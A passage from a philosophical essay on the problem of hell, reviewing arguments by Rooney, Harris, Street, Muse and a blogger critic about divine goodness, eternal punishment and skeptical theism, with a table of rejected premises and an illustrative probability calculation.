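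Rooney also makes a Moorean reply. The classical view implies that people do commit sins that separate them from God by their own fault. He thinks Christians who hold this view on the basis of revelation should be more certain of it than of any argument against it, and so should reject Talbott's premises. In earlier disputes, the person horrified by a conclusion made the Moorean reply, whereas Rooney uses it to defend the doctrine that causes the horror.

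Rooney's reply does worse on McPherson's tests than "I have hands" does. Many people outside philosophy, including many Christians, reject the classical view of sin, and others can explain how people might have come to believe it even if it is false. Rooney claims only that believers who already hold the view have good reason to reject the objections, not that he can convince those who reject it. A universalist who is equally sure of God's mercy can make the same claim for her side.

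Even if the damned are at fault, God might still share the blame for permitting their damnation. David Bentley Hart, whom Rooney discusses, denies that an all-powerful God could merely permit damnation without intending it. Rooney imagines a man, Jim, whom God keeps trying to persuade and who always refuses. If Jim could have accepted, God could have had the same world without Jim's damnation, so God neither needs nor intends it. This answer suits Arminians better than Augustinians, who believe that God could have persuaded Jim at any moment without taking away his freedom. On their view, God resembles a strong swimmer who shouts encouragement to a drowning man instead of rescuing him.

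### Reasons that nobody can see

Some Augustinians accept that God could have saved Jim. Harris (2025), in *The Problem of Hell, Efficacious Grace, and Skeptical Infernalism*, starts from the view that a good God allows terrible suffering only for a good that he could not get without it. In his example, Michael sees his friend Max about to step in front of a truck and shoots him in the leg. Saving Max's life is worth a wounded leg, but Michael could have saved him by shouting, so saving Max's life does not explain why he fired.

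Harris thinks justice fails this test. Christians believe that grace, God's free help, is always undeserved, so God could save the damned without being unjust. Human freedom fails too, because Augustinians believe that God can give grace in a way that guarantees a person will freely accept it. Harris concludes that nobody knows of any good that would justify hell.

Harris denies that not seeing God's reason for hell is evidence that there is none. If he looks round his office and sees no elephant, that is strong evidence that there isn't one, because he would have seen it. If he sees no tardigrades, which are animals too small to notice, that is no evidence that there are none, because he wouldn't have seen them anyway. He thinks God's reasons are like tardigrades. The Bible says that people know very little about the life to come, so they should not expect to see what hell is for. Harris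 calls this position skeptical infernalism (an infernalist is someone who believes in hell).

The comparison answers someone who objects only because she has looked for a justification and found none. Ruth's horror goes further, because she sees endless torment as something that no benefit to anyone else could make right. The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams turns this thought into a requirement: a God who loves each person has to make each person's life a great good to that person on the whole. If hell is so bad that the damned would have been better off never existing, no hidden good could meet this requirement, because such a life is by definition not good for the person who lives it.

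Harris agrees that this kind of hell violates the requirement, so he rejects the requirement. He gives the example of a mother who loves her murderer son but still refuses to hide him from the police. He also describes a man who rapes a woman and cuts off her arms with an axe, and doubts that God must ensure that this man's life is good for him overall. Many people will share his doubt, but he is relying on a moral intuition about what God owes people, which is the sort of thing Ruth relied on. The rapist example is also extreme, whereas the people Calvin thought God had condemned included infants.

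Another worry is that someone who cannot see God's reasons cannot tell a good God with hidden reasons from a cruel one with none. Harris answers that a believer can tell if she has strong independent grounds for thinking that God is good, since she would not expect to have those grounds if God were cruel. He adds that on some theories of knowledge, a belief that comes from a properly working faculty is justified even if the believer cannot rule out the alternative. Both answers depend entirely on grounds unrelated to hell. Jensen thinks those grounds can only be biblical, so he would have to find them in the Bible, which also teaches damnation.

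### Whether the doubt can be contained

Sharon Street's essay in *Challenges to Moral and Religious Belief* argues that doubt of this kind spreads to our judgments about reasons in general. She discusses earthly evils, not hell. If a perfectly good and all-powerful God exists, she reasons, then he had a good reason to allow every evil that has ever happened. Most evils seem to have no justification at all, so we would have to be hopeless judges of reasons. Since we are not, she concludes that no such God exists.

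Street's main example is a drunk driver who turns the wrong way onto a busy road with two frightened children in the car. Anyone who sees this should call the police. In the United States, she says, drunk driving causes a fatal accident about every 53 minutes. If God exists, God had a good reason to allow each one. Those reasons either apply to human beings too or apply only to God.

If God's reasons for allowing such accidents are also reasons for human beings, the witness has overwhelming evidence that there is often good reason to let them happen, and she ought to wonder whether this is one of those times. If they are reasons for God alone, she can't learn her own duties from what he allows and has to rely on what he tells people through conscience or scripture. But God does not speak clearly to everyone, so he must have some hidden reason for being unclear, and she should doubt whether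 she has understood him. Street thinks a consistent theist would hesitate to pick up the phone in either case, which is absurd.

The second half of her argument is weaker than the first. A father may have reasons for not explaining everything to his children, and they can still be sure he does not want them to play with knives. Similarly, God might be obscure about a great deal but clear about the duty to protect children. Street replies that evolution can explain why people have a moral sense, so we cannot assume the moral sense is God's voice. This gives a believer less reason to rely on conscience as proof of God, but someone who already believes in God may think he used evolution to give people a conscience.

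Harris does not discuss Street, but he answers a similar objection by Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy. He says the objection is less troubling for hell than for earthly evils, because nobody could rescue the damned, so nobody has to decide whether to try. That is true after death, but Christians do try to save people before then. Mirus wants them to warn their friends and pray for them. If God has a hidden reason for the damnation of some people, a missionary might wonder whether the villagers he hopes to convert are among them, and whether converting them would prevent some great good.

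The missionary can answer that God has told him to preach and will see to the rest. This separates God's reasons from the missionary's, as in the second half of Street's argument, and it is a reasonable reply to the charge of paralysis. It does less to restore his confidence in judging character. If a perfectly good being may cause or allow the worst thing that could happen to anyone, for reasons nobody can imagine, then the missionary cannot argue that any alleged act of God is too cruel for God to have done. He could not use that argument against another religion's hell, or against a man who says that God told him to kill his neighbours. He would need some other objection, such as that the Bible forbids the killing.

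In 1819 Channing made the general point that contempt for human reason leads to universal scepticism. He concluded that Calvinism was false, while Street concludes that there is no God of the kind most theists believe in.

### Disagreement and miracles

Ethan Muse, a Catholic, defended hell on a podcast in 2026. *Do We Deserve Infinite Suffering?*, a reply on the blog Bentham's Newsletter, reports two arguments. The first is a version of Edwards's argument that offences against God deserve infinite punishment because of God's dignity. The second is that people should not trust their horror at hell, because many intelligent and good people do not share it. The saints Padre Pio and Alphonsus Liguori, for example, thought that they deserved hell themselves. Muse argues that once this horror is discounted, the evidence for Catholic miracles can decide the matter, and he puts its Bayes factor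 at 10^60.

In reply to the first argument, the blogger says that if everybody deserves infinite suffering, then suffering is good, and whoever invented anaesthetics did something terrible. A God who made every second in hell worse than the one before would still be too lenient. Muse could say that only God may inflict this punishment, as only a court may imprison a thief. But it would still be good that a patient suffers during surgery, even if the surgeon had no right to cause it, and hardly anyone can believe that. The blogger adds that if wrongs against a better being are worse, there may be a limit to how much worse they get. Stealing a packet of gum from an infinitely good being does not seem infinitely bad.

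The blogger points out that Muse faces disagreement too, since intelligent people who have studied the miracles reject his conclusions. Hardly anyone outside the religions that teach eternal hell has ever thought that people deserve it, which suggests that those who do think so because of their religion. The saints' opinion is therefore much weaker evidence than the opinion of independent judges. The blogger also says that some judgements are clear enough to keep even when clever people disagree, and compares the judgement against eternal hell to a judgement against racism in 1830s America. People have felt equally sure of false doctrines, and the blogger treats this appeal to certainty as a last resort.

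The blogger grants that a Bayes factor of 10^60 would outweigh any moral objection, but denies that the evidence for anything is ever that good. A factor that large requires that there be almost no chance of seeing such evidence if Catholicism were false. If there were even one chance in a thousand that fraud, error or exaggeration would have produced equally impressive records, the factor would be at most about a thousand. Someone who began by giving Catholicism odds of 1 to 10,000 would then end up at most about 9% sure of it.

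Even a proven miracle would support a doctrine only with a further premise linking the two. If Padre Pio healed the sick by God's power, it doesn't follow that he was right about what he deserved, still less that most people go to hell, which the blogger gives as Muse's view. Weigel and Mirus, both Catholics, disagree about who is likely to be in hell.

People can also be shocked by God's mercy. Primeau (2026), in *The Real Scandal Is Heaven, Not Hell*, asks what we should think of a doctrine that promises the worst sinner, if he repents, the same eternal happiness as a faithful nun. Someone whose child was murdered may find the murderer's salvation more revolting than his damnation. These reactions are consistent, since a God who neither damned nor saved such people would offend nobody, but they make it harder to infer God's conduct from people's feelings about it. The blogger admits being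 open to a similar charge of selective horror, remarking that people who are appalled by hell tolerate enormous suffering among farm animals.

### Which premise gives way

Everyone in this dispute accepts that at least one of three claims must be false: a good God exists, a good God would not allow endless suffering, and endless suffering exists.

| What they reject | Who rejects it | Why |
|---|---|---|
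| That anyone suffers forever | Universalists, the blogger | They are surer that a good God would not allow it |
| That anyone suffers forever for a nature he was born with | Channing | Such a nature would excuse him |
| That a good God would not allow it | Calvin, Edwards, Muse | God owes sinners nothing, or they deserve it |
| That a good God would not allow it | C. S. Lewis, Rooney | The damned are there by their own fault |
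| That a good God would not allow it | Harris | God may have reasons nobody can see |
| That human goodness is the measure of God's | Mansel | Nobody can know God as he is in himself |
| That a God who did this would be good | Mill | "Good" would have lost its meaning |
| That there is a perfectly good God | Ekstrom, Street | The evils he would have to allow, in hell or on earth |

Horror shows that these claims conflict, but it does not show which one is false. Which one a person should doubt most depends on how sure they were of the others. As an example with invented figures, suppose three people are each 90% sure, because of their horror, that a good God would not allow endless suffering. They then notice the conflict and rule out all three claims being true together, treating the claims as otherwise independent.

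| Starting confidence in a good God | Starting confidence that some people suffer forever | Final confidence in a good God | Final confidence that some people suffer forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 43% |
| 99% | 80% | 97% | 30% |
| 90% | 99% | 50% | 95% |

The person in the second row moves towards universalism, and the person in the third row moves towards thinking that God is not good or that a good God would allow endless suffering. Both apply the same rule to the same horror. The person in the first row loses some confidence in both God and hell. If his horror had been weaker, and he had been only 50% sure that a good God would not allow endless suffering, he would have ended up 84% sure of a good God and 69% sure of hell.

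The assumption of independence is doubtful for anyone who learned about both God's goodness and hell from the Bible. If they decide the Bible is wrong about hell, they have less reason to trust it about God's goodness, which is what made hell seem impossible. A believer like Channing, who thinks reason independently supports God's goodness, can doubt the Bible and still have reason to believe that God is good.
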